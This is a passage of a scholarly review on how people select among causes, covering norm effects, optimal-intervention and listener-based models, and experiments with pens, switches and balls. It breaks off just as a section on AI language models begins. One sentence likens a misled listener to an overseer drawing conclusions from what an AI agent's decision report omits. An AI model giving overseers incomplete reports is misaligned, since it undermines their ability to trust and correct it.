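Lewis wanted a theory of causation that treats all the causes of an event alike. Philosophers call this an egalitarian view, and there are good reasons to hold it. To select among causes, people must already have some causes to select from. Many causal claims are also true however common the cause is. A poison that killed someone did so whether people swallow it every day or once a century. And most people assume that what causes what is a fact about the world that does not depend on anyone's interests.

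The philosophers Jon Bebb and Helen Beebee (2024) discuss a case that challenges this view. Jack, the gardener responsible for some plants, fails to water them and they die. The Queen does not water them either, and they would have lived if she had. People judge that Jack's failure caused the deaths and that the Queen's did not. Both omissions pass the but-for test, so an egalitarian has to treat them alike. If people's judgments are true, the ordinary concept of causation is not egalitarian, and it seems to depend partly on whose job it was to water the plants. An egalitarian can reply that people are mistaken, or that they deny the Queen's role only because mentioning it would be pointless.

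Woodward prefers to reject the assumption that there is a single concept of causation. People can ask many questions about the same causal structure, such as how much one factor affects another overall or along one particular path, which factors contributed to an event, and which of these to single out. Someone can therefore accept that the plants' survival depended on the Queen as much as on Jack, and still answer "Jack" when asked for the cause. People's interests determine which question they ask, but that question can still have an objectively correct answer.

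This reply works only if people take a question about what "caused" an outcome to be asking which cause to cite. In Knobe's study of the unoiled machine, Jane's rating was so low that participants seem to have denied that she was a cause, not just preferred to cite Lauren.

McDonald, in *Norms in Actual Causation*, offers a different defence, on which one event causes another only relative to a set of alternative possibilities. If the alternative is that the professor takes no pen and the assistant still takes one, the professor caused the shortage. If the roles are reversed, the assistant caused it. Both causal relations are real, and norms only lead people to focus on the professor's. The same reasoning would make the Queen's omission a real cause that people have no reason to consider.

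### The cause to act on next time

Hitchcock and Knobe argued that citing abnormal causes tends to direct attention to things worth changing. According to the optimal-intervention account, which develops this idea, people cite the factor that would be best to act on in future to bring about or prevent the outcome.

Woodward illustrates the account with a fire that needs both a lit match and dry leaves. Someone who wants to start another fire should bring a match, because the leaves will probably be dry anyway. Bringing dry leaves would achieve little, since there is rarely a lit match around. Removing either one prevents a fire. The match is therefore the better target for starting fires and no worse for preventing them.

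For the disjunctive case, he imagines a patient with two diseases, one common and one rare, each of which is enough to kill. Eliminating the common disease is the better way to prevent future deaths, because most people who would have died of it do not have the rare one. Either disease would be enough to cause a death, so the common one is the better target overall.

The table gives the probability of the outcome after someone acts on one cause and leaves the other to chance. Suppose the rare cause has a base rate of 0.05 and the common one 0.6.

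| Structure and aim | Act on the rare cause | Act on the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed, produce the outcome | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Both needed, prevent the outcome | 0 | 0 |
| Either enough, produce the outcome | 1 | 1 |
| Either enough, prevent the outcome | 0.6 | 0.05 |

People cite the rarer of two causes when the outcome needs both, and the more common one when either is enough. The cause they cite is also the best target for intervention.

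Rules are harder to fit into this account. Woodward suggests that people cite the professor because enforcing the rule is the best way to prevent another shortage of pens. But if one person is enough to set off the motion detector, making Billy obey the rule will not prevent the alarm, because Suzy will be in the room anyway. If people expect Billy to obey the rule in future, the account can explain why his rating falls, since Suzy's entry is then the one to prevent. In the pen story, however, the same expectation would give people a reason to cite the professor only if they wanted to produce a shortage, which nobody does.

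The account also raises the question of whether people favor causes that are easy to act on. Lightning is rare, and people readily cite it as the cause of a fire even though nobody can switch it on or off. Woodward would like to see experiments on whether ease of intervention affects selection independently of frequency. If it does not, people may be following a rough rule that usually picks out a good target for intervention, without checking whether they could act on it.

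It is also puzzling that people's explanation of a fire should depend on how often matches are present, since they are asking about a past event and know that a match was there. A proposal by Adam Morris and colleagues (2018) may help explain this. As *Do as I explain* (Kirfel, Harding and colleagues, 2024) describes it, people repeatedly judge whether an event of some kind caused an outcome, and use these judgments to estimate how likely it is that intervening on such an event would bring the outcome about. Each judgment concerns a past case, but together they help people decide how to act. This would explain why causal judgments follow the pattern in the table, but a theory on which people imagine normal alternatives also predicts much of that pattern. To separate the theories, an experiment has to change which intervention is best while keeping the normality of the causes the same.

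### An experiment with two switches

Kirfel and colleagues ran such an experiment, which they introduce with the example of a car whose engine keeps failing to start. A friend inspects it and finds worn spark plugs, a common cause of this problem, and a damaged timing belt, a rare one. Either fault is enough to stop the engine, and each costs about $300 to repair. The owner plans to sell the car soon and wants to spend as little as possible. When the mechanic asks why the engine failed, the owner could truthfully mention both faults, but mentioning only the spark plugs would lead to a cheaper repair.

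The experiment put 590 participants in a game show with two switches. The blue switch had an 80% chance of turning on and the orange switch a 20% chance. In one game, both switches had to be on for the team to score, and in the other, one was enough. Some participants played to win points and others to avoid losing them. The researchers also varied what a player could do to a switch before the next round:

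- **Hard:** turn it on (or off, in the games about avoiding a loss).
- **Soft:** raise its chance of turning on by 20 percentage points (or lower it by 20).
- **Fixed:** set its chance of turning on to 90% (or 10%), whatever it was before.

Participants first said which switch they would act on themselves. They then watched a round in which both switches turned on. A teammate, who knew how the switches combined but not how likely each was to turn on, was about to act on one of them and asked why the team had won or lost a point. Participants could cite the blue switch, cite the orange switch, or say that both explanations were equally good.

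In each cell below, the first figure is the chance of success (winning a point or avoiding a loss) after acting on the orange switch, which is usually off, and the second is the chance after acting on the blue switch, which is usually on.

| | Hard | Soft | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed, to win | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.32 / 0.20 | 0.72 / 0.18 |
| Both needed, to avoid a loss | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0.88 | 0.92 / 0.98 |
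| Either enough, to win | 1 / 1 | 0.88 / 1 | 0.98 / 0.92 |
| Either enough, to avoid a loss | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.20 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.72 |

The fixed interventions provide the sharpest test because the best intervention is the opposite of the one that the usual pattern of selection would suggest. If a loss needs both switches, cutting the blue switch's chance from 80% to 10% helps more than cutting the orange switch's from 20% to 10%. A useful explanation would therefore cite the blue switch, although it is the normal cause in a conjunctive structure. If either switch is enough to win, a useful explanation would cite the orange switch, although it is the abnormal cause in a disjunctive structure.

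The researchers assumed that speakers want to be both accurate and useful. In their model, the probability of giving an explanation increases with

λ × usefulness + (1 − λ) × accuracy,

where λ is between 0 and 1 and represents how much the speaker cares about usefulness. An explanation is useful to the extent that the teammate would succeed by acting on the switch it mentions. Both switches contributed equally to the result, so the model counts "both explanations are equally good" as the accurate answer and gives no credit for accuracy to an answer that cites one switch.

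Kirfel and colleagues conclude that people prefer explanations that communicate the best intervention. The model's predictions correlated at 0.87 with the switches participants chose to act on. For the explanations participants chose, the correlation was 0.61 for a version of the model that considered only usefulness and 0.47 for one that considered only accuracy, though the typical size of the errors was almost the same (0.13 and 0.14). So participants' explanations reflected what would help the teammate, but less closely than their choices of switch reflected what would help themselves.

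The design may have encouraged participants to think of explanations as advice, because they had just decided which switch they would act on and the teammate was about to make the same decision. The result shows that people can adapt an explanation to a listener's task, but readers of the pen story had no listener with a task. Kirfel and colleagues think that people had the same motive in earlier experiments, where the listener's goal was unclear or there was no listener. If so, people must have some idea of what would be useful to a listener whose goals they don't know.

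### Other purposes that selection might serve

Woodward discusses two more purposes that could explain selection. One, which he credits to Patricia Cheng, is causal attribution, or working out which cause was probably responsible for an effect. If a patient has symptoms that either of two diseases could produce, and nobody knows which is present, it makes sense to attribute the symptoms to the more common disease. If people treat disjunctive cases as problems of this kind, they will cite the normal cause, a pattern called abnormal deflation.

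This does not work directly for a fire that needs both a match and dry leaves, because neither could have caused it alone. Cheng suggests that people consider why there might have been no fire. Either the absence of a match or the absence of dry leaves would be enough to prevent one, so the structure is now disjunctive. Matches are absent more often than dry leaves are, so people attribute the absence of fire to the missing match, and therefore cite the match when there is a fire.

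The weakness of this view is that participants in these experiments know that both causes were present, so they have nothing to work out. Woodward finds this puzzling but notes that the optimal-intervention account has a similar difficulty, because on that account too, people are answering a question about other occasions.

The other purpose is to identify robustly sufficient causes, which would bring about the effect in a wide range of circumstances. Woodward's example is a malnourished patient who dies of an infection. Malnutrition alone would not have killed the patient, but it could have done so in combination with any of many infections. Without this infection, another might well have occurred, whereas a well-nourished patient would have survived. Malnutrition is therefore the more robust cause, even though it is more common than any particular infection.

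The necessity-sufficiency measure instead picks the infection, because the death needed both causes and the particular infection is rarer than malnutrition. A coroner would probably record the infection too. Someone in public health might cite malnutrition, and the optimal-intervention account seems to support this choice, since improving a patient's nutrition protects against all the infections at once. Woodward knows of no experiment on such cases. He thinks there is a good argument that people ought to cite malnutrition whether or not they do, so the account could be a reason to change how people select causes as well as an explanation of how they select them now.

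He also argues that the simpler accounts can explain the three-urn game that Quillien and Lucas used to support their effect-size model. A player needs coloured balls from two urns to win, and the most probable winning pair comes from the middle and high urns. Both balls are necessary within that pair, so people should cite the less probable one, which comes from the middle urn. In another version, the high urn gave a plain ball and the player won with the low and middle urns. By the same reasoning, people should cite the ball from the low urn, and participants did rate it highest. Konuk and colleagues found that people preferred "middle and high" to the other pairs, which fits the first step of this reasoning.

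A 2020 result from Gerstenberg and Icard is difficult for all these accounts. They showed participants animated clips of two balls, A and B, heading for a stationary ball, E. Each ball had to get past a blocker, and one blocker let balls through 80% of the time and the other 20%. In one setup both balls had to hit E to send it through a gate, and in the other, one was enough. When both balls got through, participants cited the one that was usually blocked if both were needed, and the other one if a single ball was enough. Gerstenberg and Icard therefore found both inflation and deflation in a purely physical setting.

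But when the gate needed two hits and both balls were blocked, participants chose each explanation half the time. One blocked ball was enough to keep E from going through, so the structure was disjunctive, and abnormal deflation predicts that participants would cite the ball that was usually blocked. Woodward points out that indifference makes sense if people imagine trying to reproduce what happened, since blocking either ball would keep E out. But the optimal-intervention account explains abnormal deflation by assuming that people imagine trying to prevent what happened. Without an independent way to tell which aim people have in mind, the account can explain either result.

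### A model of speakers and listeners

Harding and colleagues developed a model in which a speaker chooses an explanation by considering its effect on a listener. They assume that "the house caught fire because it had a thatched roof" is true if the thatched roof was an actual cause of the fire. Like Lewis, they treat all actual causes equally, so they explain selection by the speaker's decision about what to mention rather than by the meaning of "because".

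This assumption also separates explanations from other useful information. For example, learning that a man took birth control pills might make someone who knew very little biology less surprised that he was not pregnant. But the pills did not cause him not to be pregnant, so they do not explain it.

In the main example, a thatched house catches fire during a drought, and Bob asks Alice why. He knows about the roof and the drought, but not whether either can cause fires. He considers four possibilities equally likely: only the roof mattered, only the drought mattered, the fire needed both, or either was enough.

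The model begins with a listener who takes Alice's answer literally. If she says "because the roof was thatched", Bob rules out the possibility that only the drought mattered, and the other three remain equally likely. If she says "because there was a drought", he rules out the possibility that only the roof mattered.

In the model's next step, the speaker, Alice, works out what a literal listener would do after each answer. She chooses the answer that leads to the best result for the listener, minus any penalty for giving it, such as one for length. Suppose she knows that Bob's house has a thatched roof and that he is wondering whether to replace it. Replacing the roof is worth 0 to him in any case. Keeping it is worth 1 if only the drought mattered and −1 otherwise.

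If the fire actually needed both the roof and the drought, the two answers are equally informative, since each rules out one false possibility. But the answer about the roof is more useful to Bob. His expected payoff from keeping his own roof is −1 after that answer and −1/3 after the answer about the drought, so citing the roof gives him a stronger reason to replace his own, which is the right decision.

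Alice usually doesn't know why Bob is asking. Harding and colleagues suggest that she then tries to prepare him for an imaginary "manipulation game", in which he chooses one factor to change. He gets a point for each combination of circumstances, such as a thatched roof and no drought, in which changing that factor would affect whether there is a fire. His score is the average over all the combinations, weighted by probability. It therefore measures how much control the factor gives him, whether he wants to start fires or prevent them.

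Suppose that thatched roofs have a probability of 0.2 and droughts 0.8, so the roof is the abnormal cause. Bob's scores are:

| Bob changes | Only the roof matters | Only the drought matters | Fire needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The roof | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The drought | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If a fire needs both a drought and a flammable roof, changing the roof makes a difference only when there is a drought, which has a probability of 0.8. If either is enough to cause a fire, changing the roof makes a difference only when there is no drought, which has a probability of 0.2.

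Bob doesn't know which column is true. If Alice cites the roof, he ignores the column in which only the drought matters. His average score over the other three is about 0.67 for changing the roof and 0.33 for changing the drought, so he chooses to change the roof. If she cites the drought, the figures are reversed and he chooses to change the drought.

Alice knows which column is true. If the fire needed both causes, she should cite the roof, because Bob will then score 0.8 instead of 0.2. If either cause was enough, she should cite the drought, which improves his score by the same amount. These choices reproduce the usual pattern without assuming that speakers prefer abnormal causes.

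The model explains how people choose between two causes better than it explains how they rate a single cause. Harding and colleagues note that Bob's score is equivalent to an older measure of causal strength, the difference a cause makes to the probability of its effect. It therefore has the same weakness as that measure. When the fire needs both causes, making thatched roofs rarer would not raise the roof's score. Harding and colleagues add that the game would yield the effect-size model if it sampled circumstances closer to the actual ones.

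Which cause is useful to cite also depends on what the listener already believes. If Bob knows that the drought was a cause, citing it doesn't help him, so Alice should cite the roof.

A listener's ignorance of the facts can reverse the usual pattern. In another of their examples, Bob comes home to find that someone has been drinking his milk. He knows that it was Charlie, Dana or both, and he wants to confront whoever did it. Suppose it was both, and that Dana often takes his food while Charlie rarely does. If Alice mentions only Dana, Bob will probably confront only Dana. If she mentions only Charlie, he will probably still assume that Dana drank some too, and confront both of them. Either theft alone would have depleted the milk, so the case is disjunctive, yet Alice does better to cite Charlie, the abnormal cause. Earlier experiments on disjunctive cases did not test this prediction,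 because participants were told that both causes had occurred.

### What listeners infer from the cited cause

In the last part of the model, Bob, the listener, considers why Alice gave the answer she did. If he knows that thatched roofs are rarer than droughts and she cites the roof, he can rule out the possibility that either alone was enough to cause the fire, since she would then have cited the drought. He can infer that either only the roof mattered or the fire needed both. Harding and colleagues measure how good an explanation is by how much better off this more sophisticated listener is than he would have been without it, so an explanation can have zero or negative value.

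On this measure, it can be useful to cite a cause the listener already knows about. Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross with him. Bob knows that his lateness is part of the reason, but he also forgot Charlie's birthday last week and wonders whether that matters too. Alice has time to give only one reason and says, "Because you were late." Taken literally, this tells Bob nothing new. But Bob can infer that the birthday didn't matter, because Alice would have mentioned it if it had, so he can apologise for his lateness and not bring up the birthday.

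Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022), in *Inference from explanation*, tested whether people draw such inferences. In their introductory example, your flatmate Suzy has to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. You remember that she is good at one subject and bad at the other, but not which is which. She tells you, "I got into med school because I passed anatomy!" Most readers will guess that anatomy is the subject she is bad at. (Suzy is obviously excited, but the experiments used neutral statements, so that her tone could not give the answer away.)

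Because speakers cite the abnormal cause when the outcome needs both and the normal cause when either is enough, a listener who knows one fact about the situation should be able to infer another:

| The listener knows that | On hearing "because of A", the listener should infer that |
|---|---|
| the outcome needed both causes | A was the abnormal cause |
| either cause was enough | A was the normal cause |
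| A was abnormal | the outcome needed both causes |
| A was normal | either cause was enough |

In the first experiment, participants knew how the causes combined and inferred which one was normal. In the second, they knew which cause was normal and inferred how the causes combined. Participants drew the predicted inferences in both experiments, whether the norms were statistical or prescriptive.

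These results show that listeners expect speakers to select causes in the usual way, and that a short explanation can therefore convey more than it states. They do not show that speakers select causes in order to be useful. Listeners could draw the same inferences if they had only noticed what people tend to cite, and speakers might have acquired the habit from imagining normal alternatives or from looking for someone to hold responsible. Kirfel and colleagues say they did not design the experiments to decide between these explanations. Their account requires the speaker only to use "because" in the ordinary way, whereas Harding and colleagues' model also requires the speaker to consider how the listener will interpret it.

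Hughes, Icard and Gerstenberg extended this work to cases in which people learn from both explanations and their own observations. Participants inferred the causal connections among three variables, and the researchers compared their answers with those of an ideal learner.

### What the speaker has to know

In all of their examples, Harding and colleagues assume that the speaker is perfectly cooperative and knows exactly what happened and how the causes combined. The speaker must also know the listener's beliefs well enough to predict how each answer would change them, and both must have the same set of possible factors in mind. This last assumption excludes an important use of explanations, telling people about factors they had never considered. Harding and colleagues regard these assumptions as simplifications that later versions of the model could drop.

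People often have to explain events that they did not fully observe. *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025) reports an experiment in which 284 participants had to infer what had happened while choosing what to cite. They inferred unobserved facts from the available evidence and showed some of the usual patterns of selection. But their preferred explanations departed from the predictions in important ways, so models that assume full knowledge may not apply directly to speakers who lack it.

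A mistaken assumption about the speaker can also mislead the listener. Suppose Alice did not know about Charlie's birthday. She would still have told Bob that Charlie was cross because he was late, and Bob, wrongly taking her silence about the birthday as a sign that it didn't matter, would have left out an apology he owed. The same could happen if she knew about the birthday but wanted to spare Bob's feelings, or thought he had already realised that it mattered. An overseer faces the same risk when drawing conclusions from what an AI agent's decision report leaves out.

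## Whether norm effects remain when blame is removed

The professor who took a pen broke a rule, should have considered not taking it, and deserved some blame, so the story cannot show which of these made people call him the cause. Researchers have tried to find out by removing blame. Some replaced people with tools or rolling balls, some asked about outcomes that had not happened yet, and others described rule-breakers who had an excuse.

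### Predictions when nobody is at fault

If people select causes by imagining a more normal course of events, it should not matter whether the abnormal thing is a person. *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* illustrates this with balls drawn at random. If a win requires both a green ball and a blue one, and green balls are rare while blue ones are common, people should more readily imagine a draw without the green ball. They should then name the green ball as the cause of the win, though nobody did anything wrong.

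It is less clear what the culpable control model, on which the wish to blame biases causal judgment, predicts. In *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021) take theories of this kind to predict weaker norm effects for objects, since people can blame only agents. But Alicke and colleagues accept that norm violations explain selection when no human agent is involved. A norm effect among objects therefore refutes only the stronger claim that blame explains all norm effects. On the more modest claim that blame adds to these effects, a norm violation should still raise causal ratings more for a culpable person than for a faulty machine.

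Samland and Waldmann think participants hear "Did X cause it?" as a question about who is accountable. Nobody holds a ball accountable, so on their view a rule about the ball should not affect whether people call it a cause. Sytsma's responsibility account allows norm effects for objects, because people do call a misplaced wire responsible for a short circuit. But it gives no reason to expect a person's rare act to seem more of a cause than a common one. Accounts based on usefulness mostly agree with the normality view here, since a listener can fix a machine as well as correct a person.

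### Tools that malfunction

*Immoral professors and malfunctioning tools* (Kominsky and Phillips, 2019) addresses a result that seemed to favour the ambiguity explanation. People rate someone who breaks a moral rule as more of a cause, but earlier work found no such effect on ratings of the object that the person used. One would expect this if "cause" had a special sense that applied only to people.

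The object in such a story does nothing abnormal, though, since a stolen hammer still works as a hammer should. Kominsky and Phillips therefore also used stories about objects that malfunctioned, violating a norm of proper functioning. As Henne and colleagues describe the experiment, participants responded to malfunctioning objects much as they did to immoral agents, and tended to name whichever factor had violated a norm as the cause. Kominsky and Phillips also found that judgments about which alternatives were relevant followed the same pattern as causal judgments. Drawing attention to an alternative without mentioning morality shifted causal judgments in the same way.

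This counts against the view that norm effects come only from reading "cause" as "is accountable for". It counts less against the responsibility account, because "malfunctioned" is an evaluative word and Sytsma's participants were willing to blame a wire. The philosopher David Rose has also argued that verbal descriptions can make objects seem like agents. A vignette about a faulty tool removes moral fault, but readers may still think of the tool as having let somebody down.

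Gill and colleagues found that one part's malfunction matters more when the other part malfunctions too. A general tendency to disapprove of faulty parts would not obviously explain this interaction.

### Balls, stars and fans

Animations avoid the problem of loaded descriptions. *Expectations affect physical causation judgments* (Gerstenberg and Icard, 2020) used animations of balls and blockers to test whether norm effects merely reflect social reasoning. Participants showed both abnormal inflation and abnormal deflation.

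Deflation is the more telling result. When one hit was enough, participants preferred the other ball to the one that got past a blocker that usually stopped it. If they had called a ball "responsible" just because it unexpectedly got through, they would have preferred the unexpected ball here too, since it was just as out of place.

Neither the normality models nor the alternatives that Gerstenberg and Icard considered predicted the full pattern, which included an even split when the gate needed two hits and the blockers stopped both balls.

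Participants had to choose between two "because" sentences, which makes this result hard to interpret. An even split could mean that each participant was indifferent, or that half imagined preventing the failure and half imagined reproducing it.

Ozdemir and Walker, in *Does normality influence children's causal selections?*, ran a similar test with different devices. In two experiments, spinning stars powered either a big music box, which needed both stars to spin, or a small one, which needed only one. Participants were not told how reliable each star was, but watched it succeed or fail four times. In a third experiment, fans pushed balls towards a goal. The 179 adults chose between two explanations, either after both objects had worked or after neither had.

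| Adults' choices | Stars, one fully reliable or fully broken | Stars with 75% and 25% reliability | Fans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal cause, outcome needed both | 78% | 67% | 71% |
| Normal cause, either was enough | 79% | 86% | 79% |

The lower row combines trials in which the device worked with trials in which it did not. The trials in which it did not work match Gerstenberg and Icard's puzzling case, since one idle star was enough to keep the big box silent. If adults had split evenly in those trials, the combined figure could hardly have exceeded 75%, even if everyone in the other trials had chosen the normal cause. All three figures are higher, which suggests that adults do not generally split evenly when an outcome fails to happen, though each combination of structure and outcome had fewer than 20 adults on average.

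Children aged five to seven behaved differently. With the stars, 61 of 64 chose the normal cause, whether both causes were needed or one was enough. Ozdemir and Walker suggest that the children matched reliable objects with successes and broken ones with failures. With the fans, whose workings were visible, 43% chose the abnormal cause when both were needed, which was about chance but well above the 6% who chose it when one was enough. So children can take both frequency and causal structure into account in a setting without morals or agents. More than half of the children had first answered "both", which the question did not offer as an option.

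### Outcomes that have not happened yet

Because blame usually follows a bad result, Henne and colleagues stopped their videos before the result. In each video, two balls collided and a paddle either moved or stayed still, so that a ball was heading for a goal. Before watching, participants learned a rule, such as "the balls are not supposed to collide". They then completed the sentence "____ will cause the ball to reach the goal" by choosing the collision, the paddle, the forked tube or some other event.

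The first experiment had 275 participants, and in all three videos the rule shifted their choices towards whatever violated it. The rule multiplied the odds of that choice by about 14 and 9 in two of the videos, but by less than 3 in the video where the paddle moved. In that video, most participants chose the paddle even when the rule forbade the collision. In a second experiment, 359 people saw the paddle move as often as it stayed still, and the difference shrank but did not disappear.

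Timing explained some of the effect. A third experiment, with 365 people, varied whether the paddle moved before or after the collision. Participants favoured the more recent event as well as the one that violated the rule. The report of how these two influences combined is unreliable, because an interaction described as highly significant had a test statistic of only 0.27.

These participants had been told what was "supposed" to happen, which might have suggested that someone wanted the balls to behave a certain way. The fourth experiment removed the rule. Its 211 participants watched five videos in which either the balls always missed each other or the paddle always blocked the tube. In the final video, the balls collided and the paddle stayed still. Half of the participants read that the balls were mechanical objects, and half read that they were avatars controlled by people. The avatars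 had smiling faces.

The description led participants to see the avatars' collisions as more intentional. But it had no significant effect on which cause they chose, while the statistical norm had a large one. Henne and colleagues conclude that perceived agency is not the main explanation for the norm's effect. I would put it less strongly. The estimated interaction between agency and the norm was over half the size of the norm's effect (p = 0.09), so a study of this size could easily have missed a real difference.

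Participants also rated how responsible the ball and the paddle would be if the ball reached the goal. They held the paddle more responsible when its stillness was unusual, as Sytsma would expect. Their ratings of the ball's responsibility did not depend on whether the collision was unusual. The experiment is therefore evidence against explaining norm effects by a wish to blame, but it does not rule out an explanation based on a loose notion of responsibility that applies to objects such as paddles.

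The conclusion is also limited because the culpable control model could be amended to include anticipated blame, as Henne and colleagues note. In the first three experiments, they replaced their preregistered analysis with one that does not account for each person answering six or eight times, so those results may look more certain than they are. For every video, participants had to pick one factor from a list, and none of the videos had a clearly disjunctive structure.

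### People with an excuse, and people with a habit

Another way to remove blame is to keep the person but give them an excuse. Ozdemir and Walker describe a version of the pen story that Samland and colleagues (2016) adapted for children. Bears are allowed to take pens but hedgehogs are not, and a bear and a hedgehog each take five of the ten pens, leaving none. Both adults and five-year-olds tended to say the hedgehog caused the problem. When the hedgehog did not know the rule, the five-year-olds still named it, but adults' choices changed.

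The adults' change of mind favours an explanation based on accountability, because ignorance excuses the hedgehog without altering the rule or the number of pens. The word "problem" may have encouraged adults to think about accountability, since it prompts people to match a bad outcome with a bad act. Defenders of the normality view can reply that Kominsky and Phillips found that an agent's knowledge affects which alternatives people consider relevant, as well as which causes they name. It may be harder to imagine the hedgehog refraining if it had no reason to refrain. But judgments of relevance could themselves reflect blame.

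Some apparent effects of frequency on causal judgments about people may really be effects of foresight. In 2021 Lara Kirfel and David Lagnado argued that when two people jointly bring something about, the one who rarely acts can rely on the other to act and so is better able to foresee the outcome. Participants rated the rare actor as more of a cause, but the difference disappeared when the story removed this advantage in knowledge.

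Sytsma's studies suggest the same thing, since participants gave an act a higher causal rating when it was typical of the person. In later work, published in 2020, he asked about responsibility instead, and the results did not differ significantly from the earlier causal ratings. He would expect this if the words for causation and responsibility mean nearly the same thing, although failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none.

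Kirfel and Lagnado found higher ratings for an atypical actor, whereas Sytsma found higher ratings for a typical one. Both results would make sense if people care about what the actor could have foreseen, since someone with a harmful habit has had many chances to notice the harm. Foresight cannot explain why frequency also affects judgments about dice and balls.

### Irrelevant rules and bad luck

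In most vignettes, the broken rule exists to prevent the harm that follows. Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014), in *The good, the bad, and the timely*, used a rule with a different purpose. Alice and Zoe work for a company whose central computer does something unexpected if both log in at once. Depending on the version, it sends an empty email to a non-existent address, deletes dangerous spam or deletes important customer emails. In some versions, Zoe also breaks a rule against logging in that morning. The rule is there to keep someone free to answer the phone, and nobody knows about the fault.

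Of 2,022 participants, 1,283 answered a "Who caused ...?" question by choosing Alice, Zoe, both, neither or "not sure". The rest rated how much praise or blame each woman deserved.

| Version | Most common answer | Next most common |
|---|---|---|
| Same time, empty email | Both, 81.5% | Neither, 11.1% |
| Alice first, empty email | Both, 42.5% | Zoe, 40.0% |
| Zoe first, empty email | Alice, 47.7% | Both, 36.4% |
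| Same time, customer emails lost | Both, 48.6% | Neither, 43.2% |
| Same time, empty email, Zoe breaks rule | Zoe, 80.4% | Both, 12.0% |
| Zoe first, empty email, Zoe breaks rule | Zoe, 62.7% | Both, 20.6% |

An irrelevant rule therefore had a very large effect, even when the outcome was trivial. The normality view explains this, because there would have been no email if Zoe had obeyed the rule. But participants also blamed her (an average of −2.0 on a scale from −3 to 3), so the culpable control model explains it too. Reuter and colleagues add that people may have assumed Zoe seldom logged in at that time.

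The lost emails are harder for both views to explain. Nobody broke a rule, so Hitchcock and Knobe's theory predicts no change from the empty email. The culpable control model predicts that a bad outcome makes people look for someone to blame and exaggerate that person's part. Instead, many more participants said that neither woman was the cause, and ratings of blame stayed close to zero.

Taken literally, "neither" is wrong, because the computer would not have deleted anything if either woman had stayed away. The answer makes sense if participants took the question to mean "Whose fault was it?". Reuter and colleagues suggest that people hold someone responsible for a bad outcome only if that person intended or foresaw it, though they did not measure judgments of responsibility. They chose "who" questions because they thought "how much" questions could be read as requests for either a report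 of what happened or an explanation of it. But "who" questions are also biased, since they call for a person and not an event.

People also favoured whoever logged in later. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* reports a similar preference in a story about a death. Participants judged the later of two agents to be more of a cause and more to blame, although they thought the death would have been less likely without the earlier agent (14.8% on average) than without the later one (22.6%). Henne and colleagues found a preference for recent events with balls and paddles, so blame probably doesn't fully explain the preference.

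### When one cause pre-empts another

Normality may not matter when only one candidate cause produced the outcome. Woodward cites unpublished collision experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which base rates had no effect. The simplest necessity-sufficiency formula for disjunctive structures would wrongly predict an effect there, but a model that represents which object arrived first might not.

Woodward also discusses a story in which a bet pays out if either of two players scores a three-point basket. If one scores early and the other late, people credit the early basket. Other researchers called this a preference for earlier events, but Woodward replies that the late basket made no difference because the bet was already won. Until Cheng and colleagues publish their collision experiments, this result is best treated as a reason to check that both candidate causes contributed before looking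 for norm effects.

### What is left of each account

The evidence for the normality view is strongest in cases about objects and chance events, where the view explains both inflation and deflation. Cases about people contradict the version on which normality is the only influence, because excuses, habits and bad luck all change participants' answers in ways that the view's usual definition of a norm does not predict.

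The culpable control model can still be defended as a claim that blame can raise causal ratings. The increase must be small enough, though, that a rule-breaker's rating still falls in disjunctive structures, as Icard and colleagues found. The responsibility account explains the findings on habits and the lost emails well, but extending it to balls does not explain why causal structure reverses the preference for abnormal causes. Samland and Waldmann are probably right that some questions invite a judgment of accountability, but their explanation cannot cover malfunctioning tools or animated balls.

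The accounts based on usefulness come out of these experiments largely untested, because nobody gave participants a listener with a goal.

### An experiment that could decide

A better test would vary permission, frequency and blame separately, for the same person and the same outcome. The motion detector would serve. Suzy is always allowed in the room and is there on about half of all days. Billy's circumstances vary in four ways:

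- **Permission:** the rule allows him in, or it does not.
- **Blame:** the notice he received says that he may enter, or that he may not. A misprint makes the notice wrong in half of the versions.
- **Frequency:** he comes in on most days, or hardly ever.
- **Structure:** the alarm needs two people, or one.

The misprint separates rule-breaking from fault, which usually go together. Billy can break the rule innocently, or do something permitted while believing it is forbidden.

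This gives 16 versions of the story. Each participant would read one and answer one of four questions: how far they agree that Billy caused the alarm, which of two "because" sentences is better, whether his entry helped to set off the alarm, or how responsible he is. With 50 people for each combination of version and question, the experiment would need 3,200. For one structure and one question, comparing two groups of 200 would test any one factor, and Icard and colleagues detected deflation with roughly half as many. Separate participants should rate how much Billy is to blame and how easily they can imagine him staying away, as Reuter and colleagues did for blame, so that one answer does not shape another.

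The main test is whether an influence changes direction with the causal structure. An influence that works through normality should raise Billy's rating when the alarm needs two people and lower it when one is enough, whereas blame should raise it in both cases.

| Change to the story | Normality view | Culpable control | Responsibility account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule innocently, two people needed | Higher | Little change | Little change |
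| Permitted, but thinks he is breaking the rule, two people needed | Little change | Higher | Probably higher |
| Comes in rarely, two people needed | Higher | Little change | No higher |
| Knowingly breaks the rule, one person enough | Lower | Higher | Higher |

The question of whether Billy's entry helped to set off the alarm tests Samland and Waldmann's explanation. If they are right, permission and blame should affect answers about what Billy "caused" but not answers to this question. Sytsma's account predicts that answers to the "caused" and "responsible" questions will follow the same pattern across all 16 versions.

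A defender of the normality view could reply that Billy's mistaken belief changes which alternatives come to mind. The separate ratings of how easily people imagine him staying away would test this. If the reply is right, his belief should lower his causal rating when one person is enough. If his belief instead raises the rating in both settings, while actual permission raises it in one and lowers it in the other, then people are using both normality and blame, and we could estimate from the data how much each contributes.

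## Whether AI systems judge normality and select causes as people do

A model can differ from people in what it treats as normal or in how it uses normality to pick a cause. In the pen story, a model might wrongly treat professors as entitled to the department's pens, and it would then have no reason to single out Professor Smith, even if it always cited rule-breakers. Another model might have the rule right but cite the rule-breaker in every case, including disjunctive ones, where people rate a rule-breaker as less of a cause. Stating the rule more clearly would correct the first error but not the second.

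The evidence on both questions comes from large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Most current AI agents run on them.

### Where a model's sense of normal can come from

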